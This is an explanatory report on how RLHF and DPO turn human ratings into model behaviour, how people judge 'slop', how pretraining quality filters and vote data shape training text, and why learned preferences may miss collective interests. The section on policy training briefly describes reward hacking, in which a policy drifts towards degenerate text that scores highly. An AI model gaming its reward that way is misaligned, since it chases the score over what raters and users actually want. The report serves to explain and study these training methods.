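# Learning what people judge to be good content, and why learned preferences fall short of collective interests

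## How ratings become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary, but nobody can specify one in advance. The method is older than today's chatbots, which are built on language models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used it to train programs to play Atari games, based on people's choices between clips of play. InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, established the procedure that most later work builds on, and ChatGPT made the method famous. People's ratings have since shaped much of how chatbots write, including the length, layout and warmth of their answers.

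A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, so the model continues whatever a user types. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in its raw form, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same raw model, answered in two sentences and stopped. The first step towards that behaviour is instruction fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on questions paired with good answers (InstructGPT needed about 10,000 examples). Training on ratings comes next. From here on, "base model" means the model just before that step, when it can already answer a question.

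### From a rater's choice to a score

Suppose a user asks for a notice to post on her neighbourhood message board saying that her cat is missing. The developer has the base model write two responses. The first plainly describes a grey tabby with white paws, last seen on Tuesday near the school, and gives a phone number. The second gives the same facts but adds a headline in capitals and a plea for help. A rater, a person whose judgement the developer records for training, reads both and picks the second.

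That choice is a pairwise comparison, the most common kind of rating in this work. Other kinds include scores out of five, thumbs up or down, and upvotes. Developers rely on comparisons because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A comparison shows only that the rater thought one response was better than the other, so the chosen response may still be poor or even incorrect. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer may merge their choices immediately, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists merging as a separate step because it is a decision in its own right.

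With tens of thousands of such comparisons in hand (InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts), the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer at the end, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody tells it what the right scores are. The developer only has choices, and needs some assumption that links choices to scores. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the Bradley–Terry model, after a statistics paper of 1952, as the most common one. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then:

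P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The probability that a rater prefers B depends only on B's score minus A's. If the gap is 0, the rater is equally likely to prefer either response. A gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt therefore wouldn't change these probabilities, and a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another response's score.

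Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices look likely. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, a number that training then pushes down:

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the begging notice scores one point above the plain one, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the begging notice and 1.31 if the rater chose the plain one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and perhaps past each other. Each adjustment changes the whole reward model, so it also moves the scores of other notices with similar features. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because further passes make the reward model fit the quirks of its data.

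When raters split, the fitted gap between two responses' scores makes the predicted probability match the split, provided the model is free to give each response any score. If 73 raters in 100 pick the begging notice, the gap is about 1. It would be the same if every rater were torn and picked that notice 73% of the time, so the gap can't distinguish the two cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared standard. The scores must also carry over to responses nobody compared, to prompts nobody tried, and from the raters who took part to everyone who will use the system.

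### From a score to a policy

The developer then trains the language model further. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a given prompt. The developer gives the policy prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), uses the reward model to score its responses, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In the basic recipe, raters don't read any of these new responses, because the reward model scores them instead.

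Left to itself this procedure goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters compared. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes what follows: the policy drifts towards degenerate text that happens to get a high score, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The quantity that training pushes up is

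average score − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy makes some responses much more likely than the base model did. The number β sets the strength of optimisation. With a small β the penalty dominates and the policy stays close to where it began; with a large β the score dominates. (Notation varies. Lambert and many others use β for the weight on the penalty itself, which is the inverse of the β used here.)

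For this objective the best possible policy has a known form:

probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication the probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula describes the target of training, which real training only approximates. Rawat interprets it in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior belief about which responses are plausible and the score as the new evidence.

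The missing cat example shows how strongly β affects the policy. Suppose the base model writes only these two notices, the plain one 75% of the time and the begging one 25% of the time, and the begging one scores one point higher. The policy writes the begging notice about 48% of the time when β is 1, 87% when β is 3, and more than 99.9% when β is 10. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases. 27 in 100 of them prefer the plain notice, even though the policy almost never writes it when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues point out that when β is large, a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability, so mistakes that look minor in the reward model can have large effects on the policy. However, if the base model gives a response zero probability, the policy will never produce it, however high its score.

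### Training without a reward model, and rating without people

Running all this is laborious, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published a shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the policy formula. If the best policy is the base model reweighted by the scores, then the scores can be worked out from the policy. Each response's probability is divided by its probability under the base model, and the logarithm of that ratio is divided by β. With β at 3, the begging notice went from 25% to 87% and the plain one from 75% to 13%. The first probability was multiplied by about 3.5 and the second by about 0.17. The ratio of those factors is about 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and dividing by β gives back the gap of 1 between the two scores.

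So a developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the score gap:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) × [log(π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_base(rejected))] )

Here π is the policy's probability for a response, π_base is the base model's, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. The rescaling constant from the policy formula is the same for both responses and cancels out. The result depends only on the policy, the base model and the raters' choices, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or rounds of writing and scoring. DPO takes less computing and is much simpler to run, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct, though Lambert finds that full reinforcement learning still gives better results. For the questions in this report, the two methods are similar, because DPO also fits Bradley–Terry scores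 to merged ratings, although the scores are implicit in the policy.

Other changes concern who does the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and later picks the better of two responses according to one of the principles. Those picks replace human comparisons about harm. Other developers simply ask an existing model which of two responses is better. Since late 2024 many have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade each response to a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It includes a hard rule that there be exactly five and a softer principle that the language be engaging.

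AI ratings are attractive partly because they are cheaper. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of his book, puts one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and one AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not strongly biased, while AI ratings are consistent but biased, so their errors all go in the same direction. Some researchers send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model, and NVIDIA has mixed the two sources for several of its models. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how they divide the work, but Lambert reports that the industry still treats good human data as a serious competitive advantage. Rawat observes that none of these substitutions changes the objective. They change where the labels come from, and therefore whose preferences the score could express, such as those of a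 developer who wrote the principles or whatever preferences went into training the model that does the rating.

Preference training also makes up a smaller share of a model's training than it did in 2022. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers now train models on the results of those checks and spend growing amounts of computing power doing so. In some recent methods, they train separate specialist models for different skills and then merge them into one. But a computer cannot check whether a notice about a cat is good, and for most of what people would call content, developers have only preference judgements to train on. The final round of training for DeepSeek's R1, one of the best-documented reasoning models, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

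### Ratings, preferences and interests

The claim that a policy trained this way "does what people want" could mean many different things, as the message board illustrates.

A rating is a recorded act, such as a tap on the thumbs-up button or a choice between two notices. A preference is a person's stable ordering of options, which a rating may or may not express. For example, a resident might give a thumbs up to every rumour of a burglary because rumours are startling. But if asked on a quiet evening what she would like to see on the notice board, she might put road closures and bin days well above rumours. A similar problem arises with professional raters, whose standards can shift over a long run of comparisons, while training treats each comparison as independent.

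An interest is whatever makes a person's situation better, whether or not anyone has expressed it. The same resident has an interest in knowing that the water will be off on Thursday, even if she would scroll past the announcement and rank it low if asked.

A collective preference is a single ordering for a group, produced from its members' preferences by some rule. One board might sort posts by total thumbs up, while another puts a post on top if it would beat every other post in a head-to-head majority vote. These rules can produce different orderings from the same residents' preferences. A reward model fitted to many people's ratings also produces an ordering for a group. Halpern and colleagues write that it collapses conflicting judgements into "a single collective preference", and voting theorists have long studied the rule it applies.

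A collective interest is what is good for a group's members together, including the effects of each one's choices on the others. The missing-cat notice shows how preferences can fall short of it. Anyone with something to announce does better with a notice in capitals, because it draws attention away from the other notices. Suppose every resident therefore prefers a notice in capitals and asks an AI system for one. Soon no notice stands out, and the announcement about the water is hard to find. The residents would all be better off with a board of plain notices, but any reasonable rule for merging their preferences would rank the notice in capitals first, because they all prefer it.

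The training method described above uses only ratings. Whether it reaches anything further along this list depends on two things. The first is whether the score captures what the raters were judging or some feature of the text that happened to go with it. The second is whether, where the score does capture their judgement, a policy trained to raise it serves the group.

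## What people mean by good and worthless content

A rater who prefers one lost-cat notice to another might be judging whether it is accurate, whether it will help find the cat, or whether it sounds like a person wrote it. The developer records only which notice the rater chose. What a reward model can learn from such choices depends on what people are judging when they call content good or worthless.

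People use the word "slop" for content they consider worthless, and researchers have tried to measure it. Merriam-Webster defines it as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity. Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, prefers a definition that the programmer Simon Willison passed on from a Bluesky user, under which slop takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, say that slop typically looks competent on the surface, takes little effort to make, and is easy to mass-produce. Belshaw, in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, objects that these criteria keep shifting, since technology has long made it easier to produce better-looking content.

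These definitions combine three ideas of quality. The first is about the text itself, such as whether it is true and coherent and how much it conveys per sentence. The second is how well the text serves a reader's purpose, so the same page can suit a beginner and be useless to an engineer. The third is about production, including who or what made the content, how much effort it took, and how much similar content exists. Content that is good in one of these senses is often good in the others, but not always.

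### Three hard cases

Suppose a resident asks an AI system when the water will be off. It replies with four paragraphs about pipe maintenance and gives the time at the end. The reply is accurate and coherent but thin, and it serves her purpose poorly, though it might suit someone writing a leaflet about the works. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which someone asks how to improve a marathon time and gets a list of the health benefits of running. Nothing in the list is wrong, and a reader can see the fault only by comparing it with the question.

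Readers tend to rate a moving story lower once they learn that a machine wrote it, even though the text is the same. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower and found it less authentic when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to. The penalty was consistent but modest, averaging 6.2% according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

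The size of the penalty depends on what the writing is for. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) gave 261 readers in Japan texts such as a letter of thanks, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. The readers rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited a stated share of the text, and rated the author again, though GPT-4o had actually written all of it. Their opinion of the author generally fell, most steeply for social and interpersonal writing. Some readers may have guessed what change the researchers were looking for, but the pattern makes sense because a letter of thanks is partly evidence that somebody took the trouble to write it.

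Where a text comes from can also affect whether it is true. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), one reader of AI-generated stories about a civic issue complained, "I thought they were real people not made up stories". A reward model gives the same story the same score whoever wrote it, so it can reflect this judgement only through wording that sounds human or mechanical.

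That substitute is unreliable, because human writing can also read as slop. Shaib and colleagues print a news article by a human journalist in which an annotator marked several signs of slop. The article cannot be slop by Merriam-Webster's definition, but a reader who finds it padded and formulaic may still be right. Online, readers often direct the charge at the writer. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Campbell, a deaf woman who has relied on writing since childhood and whose Reddit posts other users mistake for AI output. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, collected 7,500 accusations of AI use from 25 million comments on Hacker News and Reddit. They conclude that such accusations now work mainly as social gatekeeping, and that linguistic features don't reliably separate AI writing from human writing.

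People also disagree about what sounds like AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 surveys of students in Vermont with 11,882 warning tags that Wikipedia editors placed on pages. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with an enthusiastic, promotional tone. Each group seems to notice what is out of place in its own setting. An encyclopedia, for example, is supposed to be neutral, so enthusiasm stands out. However, three of the 797 editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the Wikipedia evidence mostly reflects the habits of a few people.

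### Measuring slop in text

Shaib and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to break down slop. They first asked 19 people working in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop" and list its characteristics. Only 11 had come across the word in connection with AI. Relevance came up most often, in nine answers, followed by factuality and repetition, in seven each. The researchers grouped the answers into three themes and, after testing, settled on seven codes.

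| Theme | Code | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information |
| | Relevance | Content that does not address the question or task |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements |
| | Bias | A one-sided claim, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation that makes the text hard to follow |
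| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or a voice that does not suit the context |

Most of these are properties of the text, but nobody can judge relevance without knowing the task, or tone without knowing the audience. The list doesn't include how the text was produced, and annotators were warned in their guide that recognising a text as AI-written doesn't make it slop.

Five professional copy-editors tried the scheme in a pilot, and three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, did the main work. They read news articles, some by journalists and some by language models, and short answers that models had written to real search queries. Each editor covered 71 articles and 41 answers. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgements. For every text, the editor first marked it as slop or not slop, then highlighted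 the faulty passages and assigned codes to them.

The editors' highlighting overlapped a good deal. Span precision, the share of one editor's highlighting that another editor also highlighted, was 0.80 for one pair and 0.64 and 0.67 for the other two. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement. A text that neither editor marked counts as a perfect match, and one editor highlighted about ten passages per text while another highlighted three, so some overlap would have occurred by chance.

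On whether a text as a whole was slop, the editors hardly agreed at all. The usual measure for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. On average, the editors called 36% of texts slop. Two editors who did so at random would both say yes to about 13% of texts and both say no to about 41%, so they would agree on about 54%. A kappa of 0.11 would require agreement on about 59%.

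Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks worse when a label is uncommon. Suppose two editors each call five of 100 texts slop, but only one text is on both lists. They agree on 92 texts, but would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is just 0.16. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, would be 0.91 because the 91 texts that both editors passed raise it much more. On the copy-editors' verdicts, AC1 is between 0.07 and 0.21, so rarity explains little of the disagreement, and 36% isn't very rare in any case. For news articles alone, AC1 was higher, between 0.12 and 0.42. With only 55 shared texts, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction, so the results are consistent with modest agreement but not strong agreement.

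The editors agreed more on some of the individual codes. AC1 was 0.75 for factuality, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence, against 0.24 for relevance and tone and 0.15 for structure. The factuality figure is weak evidence that people agree most about facts, which they can check, because it depends heavily on one pair of editors. That pair reached 0.83, while the other pairs reached only 0.17 and 0.30. The editors also marked factual faults in under a third of the texts, so much of their agreement was that a text had none, and kappa for factuality was only 0.18.

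### From faults to a verdict

The more passages the editors highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to have called it slop (a correlation of 0.63). All seven codes helped predict the verdict. Relevance was the strongest predictor, followed by density and tone. Relevance and tone are also among the codes the editors agreed on least.

The problems that predicted the verdict also varied by type of text and by editor. For the short answers, factual errors and poor structure were the best predictors. For news, the verdict was associated with problems of coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, but factuality was not a significant predictor. One editor responded to density, relevance, factuality and bias. For another, only density, which in practice meant wordiness, had a clear effect. No code had a clear effect for the third.

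Shaib and colleagues then gave the annotation guide to three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, and asked for the same yes-or-no verdict. The models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their kappa with the human labels was close to zero. The low rate of slop verdicts is more telling than the low agreement, because the editors agreed no better with each other and a model could hardly have agreed with all of them. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it found at least one fault in 80% of articles, close to the editors' 82%, but it mostly picked out different passages. The scores of an existing reward model for writing quality correlated more strongly with the number of faults in news articles (0.48) than with the verdict (0.25).

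### Slop on Reddit

Copy-editors working from a guide are unusual readers. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) studied how people use the word unprompted in 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, mostly about images and videos. The largest theme, with 305 instances, was defects in the content. Some of these resemble the copy-editors' codes, such as incoherent plots (63) and falsehoods (39). Others don't, and 92 were complaints about immoral content, such as videos of animals in distress, that better editing would not resolve.

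In another 35 instances, posters rejected content because no human had made it. One poster liked the idea behind an image promoting acceptance of transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. A further 110 instances were about platforms rather than individual items. Posters complained that feeds showed them the same cats in slightly different plots, and that pressing "not interested" hundreds of times made no difference. Ratings of individual clips would not capture the effect of this repetition, because a clip that is funny once can be tiresome as the fiftieth near-copy, and the copies take up room in a feed that everyone shares.

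But 68 instances expressed enjoyment. Some posters called a video slop and liked it anyway, and others argued that whatever they liked couldn't be slop. Kommers and colleagues argue that slop meets real cultural and economic demand. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this argument neglects the social and technical setting in which slop appears. Li and Banks treat slop as a loosely bounded category that audiences dispute and platforms help to create. Their study is limited because they searched for the phrase "AI slop", which selected people who already used it, and because one researcher did the initial coding. Even in this group, complaints about provenance were far less common than complaints about the content.

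### One quality or several

If every editor perceived the same quality with some error, the remedy for low agreement would be to add editors, because their errors would average out. Differences in strictness would also be easy to handle. Suppose two editors rank 100 texts identically, but one calls the worst 20 slop and the other calls the worst 50 slop. They agree on 70 texts and have a kappa of 0.4, well above anything the copy-editors reached. So the copy-editors either ranked the texts differently or gave first impressions that were close to arbitrary. Asking the same editors to judge the texts again would help to tell which, since one person's ratings can also change from day to day.

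The editors probably disagreed in large part because they ranked faults differently. They often stopped at the same passages, but each editor's verdict was associated with different faults, and the faults that mattered also differed between news articles and short answers. This small study suggests that there are several qualities to learn, that people can identify some of them fairly consistently, and that the overall verdict depends on how a particular reader weighs them for a particular purpose. For some readers and some kinds of writing, who made the text also affects the verdict.

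A reward model has to reduce all these judgments to one number. Pairwise comparisons remove differences in how strict raters are, but not in how they rank content. If one rater minds errors most and another minds padding most, a model fitted to both may learn a weighting of the two faults that neither rater holds. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of that weighting more precise. A developer could instead collect a separate rating for each fault, as rubrics allow, but would then have to decide how much padding is as bad as one false statement.

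## Quality judgements built into training text

Raters can only compare responses that the base model is able to write, and what it writes depends on the text it learned from. Most of that text comes from the web, and developers discard much of what they collect before training. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 snapshots of the public web, then cut it to 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. Some of the discarded text is obvious rubbish, such as gibberish and leftover menu text. In less obvious cases, somebody has to decide which pages are worth learning from, long before any rater sees a response.

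### How a quality filter works

A common method is classifier-based quality filtering, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests. The developer first picks a small set of documents to represent good text, such as Wikipedia articles. A random sample of web pages represents ordinary text, and nobody checks whether those pages are bad. The developer then trains a small model, called a classifier, to tell which set a document came from. The classifier gives each document a number between 0 and 1, which is used as its quality score. The developer scores the whole web collection and keeps the top fraction, for example the top 10%.

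If the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score for a document x is

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how common such a document is among the good examples and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. A high score therefore requires two things. The document must resemble the good examples, and it must be unusual for the web.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which 200 answer questions and 800 are local news reports, and half of each kind is well written. The developer's 100 good examples are all well written, but 90 are answers and only 10 are news reports. A random 100 pages from the collection would include about 10 well-written answers and 40 well-written reports. So well-written answers score 90/(90 + 10), or 0.9, and well-written reports score 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2. Badly written pages score 0. If the developer keeps the top 10% of pages,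 they keep the 100 well-written answers and discard every news report, including the 400 well-written ones.

If more news is added to the good examples, so that they contain 50 answers and 50 reports, the answers score 0.83 and the reports 0.56. The answers still take every place, but the reports now lose only because news is common on the web.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a filter trained on good examples that were mostly questions with answers gave scores of 0% to many well-formed and informative texts. The suggested explanation is that news-style writing is common on the web but largely absent from the good examples, so the filter learned to treat the format as a sign of low quality.

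Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on text filtered at different levels of strictness, using several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But it often made them worse at predicting the good examples, and for two of the sets, the strictest filtering gave worse predictions than no filtering. When the researchers divided one good set into ten groups by the filter's score, only the high-scoring groups became steadily easier to predict as filtering got stricter. In effect, the filter had also rejected the part of the good set that looked like ordinary web text.

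The researchers also ran a more demanding test. Clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it may predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. They saw this effect with mixtures of clean and dirty documents they had made themselves, but not with the subsets the filter chose. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than of general quality. A filter can evidently improve a model's test results without measuring quality more broadly.

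### Early filters: Reddit votes and GPT-3

Developers have used people's votes to select training text since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI trained the model on web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public replica of this collection and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and that the most common sources were large British and American news outlets. The voters were also not typical of the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

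In 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 using the GPT-2 collection, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, then used it to filter a much larger body of web text. Reddit votes on links had shaped the GPT-2 collection, so they also influenced which pages the filter kept, including pages that no Reddit user had voted on.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, articles entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

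Articles also scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with one extra point, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

The researchers then compared the scores with other standards of good writing. Articles from news outlets with a poor record for accuracy scored about as high as articles from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and were much more closely related to the question the student had answered. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction. The study used a reconstruction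 of the filter and didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so it shows which texts such a filter favours but not how training on them changes a model.

### Filters trained on a model's scores or on answers

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, was made with one of the best-documented recent filters. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on knowledge suited to primary and middle schools so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 9% of the text. On 50,000 held-out pages, the smaller model reproduced Llama 3's judgements fairly well, but this didn't test whether those judgements were correct.

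The researchers compared language models trained on equal amounts of text from the two collections. With the educational text, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The filter had favoured pages about education and history and cut back on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the educational text was better than the other at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting posts on Reddit and Twitter. The researchers chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on academic tests and on tests of other abilities. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) discusses another possible problem, which is that filters like this may reward an encyclopedic style instead of educational content.

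*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data that also produced the widely used DCLM collection, took answers to questions as its examples of good text. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-generated instructions and responses. Others came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. From the forum, the developers used only top answers that scored at least 5, on questions with at least three comments. The result favours the style of instructions and answers over that of encyclopedias and books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out.

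The choice of examples affects what a model is good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on the two collections and found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on academic tests and DCLM on two tests of common sense. Its developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. For *MiniCPM4* (2025), developers gathered several kinds of candidate examples, including highly scored web pages, answers to questions and textbook-style writing, and kept those that improved a language model in trial training. This method treats examples as good if they raise the model's test results, so the judgement depends largely on which tests the developers choose.

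### Training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on popular but trivial text harms language models. From a million public Twitter posts, they selected "junk" posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. They further trained four existing language models on one set or the other, using about 1.2 million tokens in each case, and then gave every model the same short round of instruction fine-tuning.

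Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, answered 77.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly before training on any of the posts, 72.1% after training on the control posts, and 57.2% after training on the junk. Mixtures of the two gave scores in between. On a test of finding information in long documents, the corresponding scores were 93.9%, 89.7% and 71%. In most of the wrong answers to the science questions, the models skipped some or all of their reasoning. Later training on up to 50,000 ordinary instruction examples helped, but the science score stayed 17 points below the original model's.

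The short posts could account for much of this, since a model trained on fragments may learn to write fragments. To separate the two factors, the researchers selected posts by length alone and by popularity alone. On the science questions, training on popular posts led to scores 16.6 points lower than training on posts with no reactions, while training on short posts led to scores 10 points lower than training on long ones. For long documents, length mattered more than popularity.

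They also had a language model sort posts by content, separating sensational or superficial ones from the rest. Training on this junk did less damage, and for most abilities, replacing just 20% of it with better posts brought scores back to around the control level.

Xing and colleagues call this a pilot study. The models were small by current standards, and even training on the control posts changed them, making them do worse on one safety test. Developers also don't normally finish a model's training with only tweets. Still, the results suggest that reactions to a post can be a poor guide to its value as training text, and that a rule like GPT-2's may work for links to long articles but not for short posts.

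### Votes as preference data

Developers can also use votes in place of paid comparisons. On Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, many questions have several answers with different scores. If one answer to a question about a leaking tap has 40 points and another has 12, developers can record the first as chosen and the second as rejected, and train a reward model on the pair. This produces a great many comparisons at almost no cost.

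However, a score of 40 doesn't mean that 40 people compared the two answers and preferred the first. Most voters may have read only one of them. The first answer may also have been posted hours earlier, when more people were looking. A developer can reduce the effect of timing by using only pairs in which the higher-scoring answer came later. Voters also influence each other, which is harder to correct for.

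A comment with many early upvotes may simply be good, so observation alone can't measure that effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, therefore assigned first votes at random. Their five-month experiment with a news site similar to Reddit covered 101,281 comments according to MIT News. Comments received an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to rate it positively, and its final score was on average 25% higher.

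If two equally good comments would each have ended with a score of 8, a stray upvote at the start would raise one of them to about 10. A developer who pairs them would then record a preference that isn't based on any difference in the quality of the text.

Artificial downvotes had little lasting effect on that site, because some voters followed them while others corrected them. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or general news. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the first vote led more people to vote, but apparently not different kinds of people. Part of the effect was that similar people voted differently.

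Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself and got a partly different result. A random upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments' average scores. A random downvote lowered comments' scores by 37%, with no sign of the correction seen in the earlier experiment. Reddit places higher-scoring comments nearer the top, so an early downvote also means fewer people see the comment. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how a site is built, which makes it difficult to remove with a single adjustment.

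Social influence can also change which items become most popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The rest, randomly assigned to eight groups, also saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Because the groups had the same songs and similar listeners, differences in the songs' popularity between groups had to come from chance and from people following each other.

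In all eight groups, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among people who chose independently. The groups also disagreed about which songs were hits. Songs that did best with independent listeners rarely did badly, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Both the concentration and the disagreement increased when the researchers listed songs in order of downloads. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts showed people download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

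Votes still carry information, especially about the very best and worst items. But a hundred votes that influenced each other provide less information than a hundred separate opinions, and collecting more of them doesn't reliably cancel the error. A reward model trained on such votes will learn the effects of lucky early votes as if they were preferences.

### How these judgements differ from paid ratings

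A developer chooses and pays its raters, and usually gives them written instructions. The votes that shaped GPT-2's data came from whoever was using Reddit, and those people did not know they were selecting text for a language model. An upvote on a link might have meant that the voter found it funny, or expected it to annoy people the voter disliked. Voters on Explain Like I'm Five were at least judging explanations, but they were judging them as answers for the person who asked. Llama 3 supplied the quality judgements for FineWeb-Edu, and its own training had included human preferences, so some earlier raters' tastes may have passed into the training text of later models.

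Paid ratings can't easily undo this selection, because training on them only reweights what the base model already writes. Suppose one style of answer scores a point higher than all the alternatives and β is 1. If the base model uses that style 10% of the time, the policy will use it about 23% of the time. If filtering has cut the base model's share to 1%, the policy will use it less than 3% of the time, even though raters like it just as much.

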